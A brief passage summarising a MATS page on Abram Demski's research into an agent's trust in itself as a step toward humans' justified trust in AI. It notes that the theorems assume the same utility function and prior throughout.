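MATS's page *Abram Demski* describes an agent's trust in itself as the simpler starting case for his research program, which aims at humans' justified trust in AI. In that harder case, a person takes the place of the agent's earlier self and asks whether they would want to change the AI's decisions. The proofs of all three theorems require the same utility function and prior throughout, which the person and the AI may not share.
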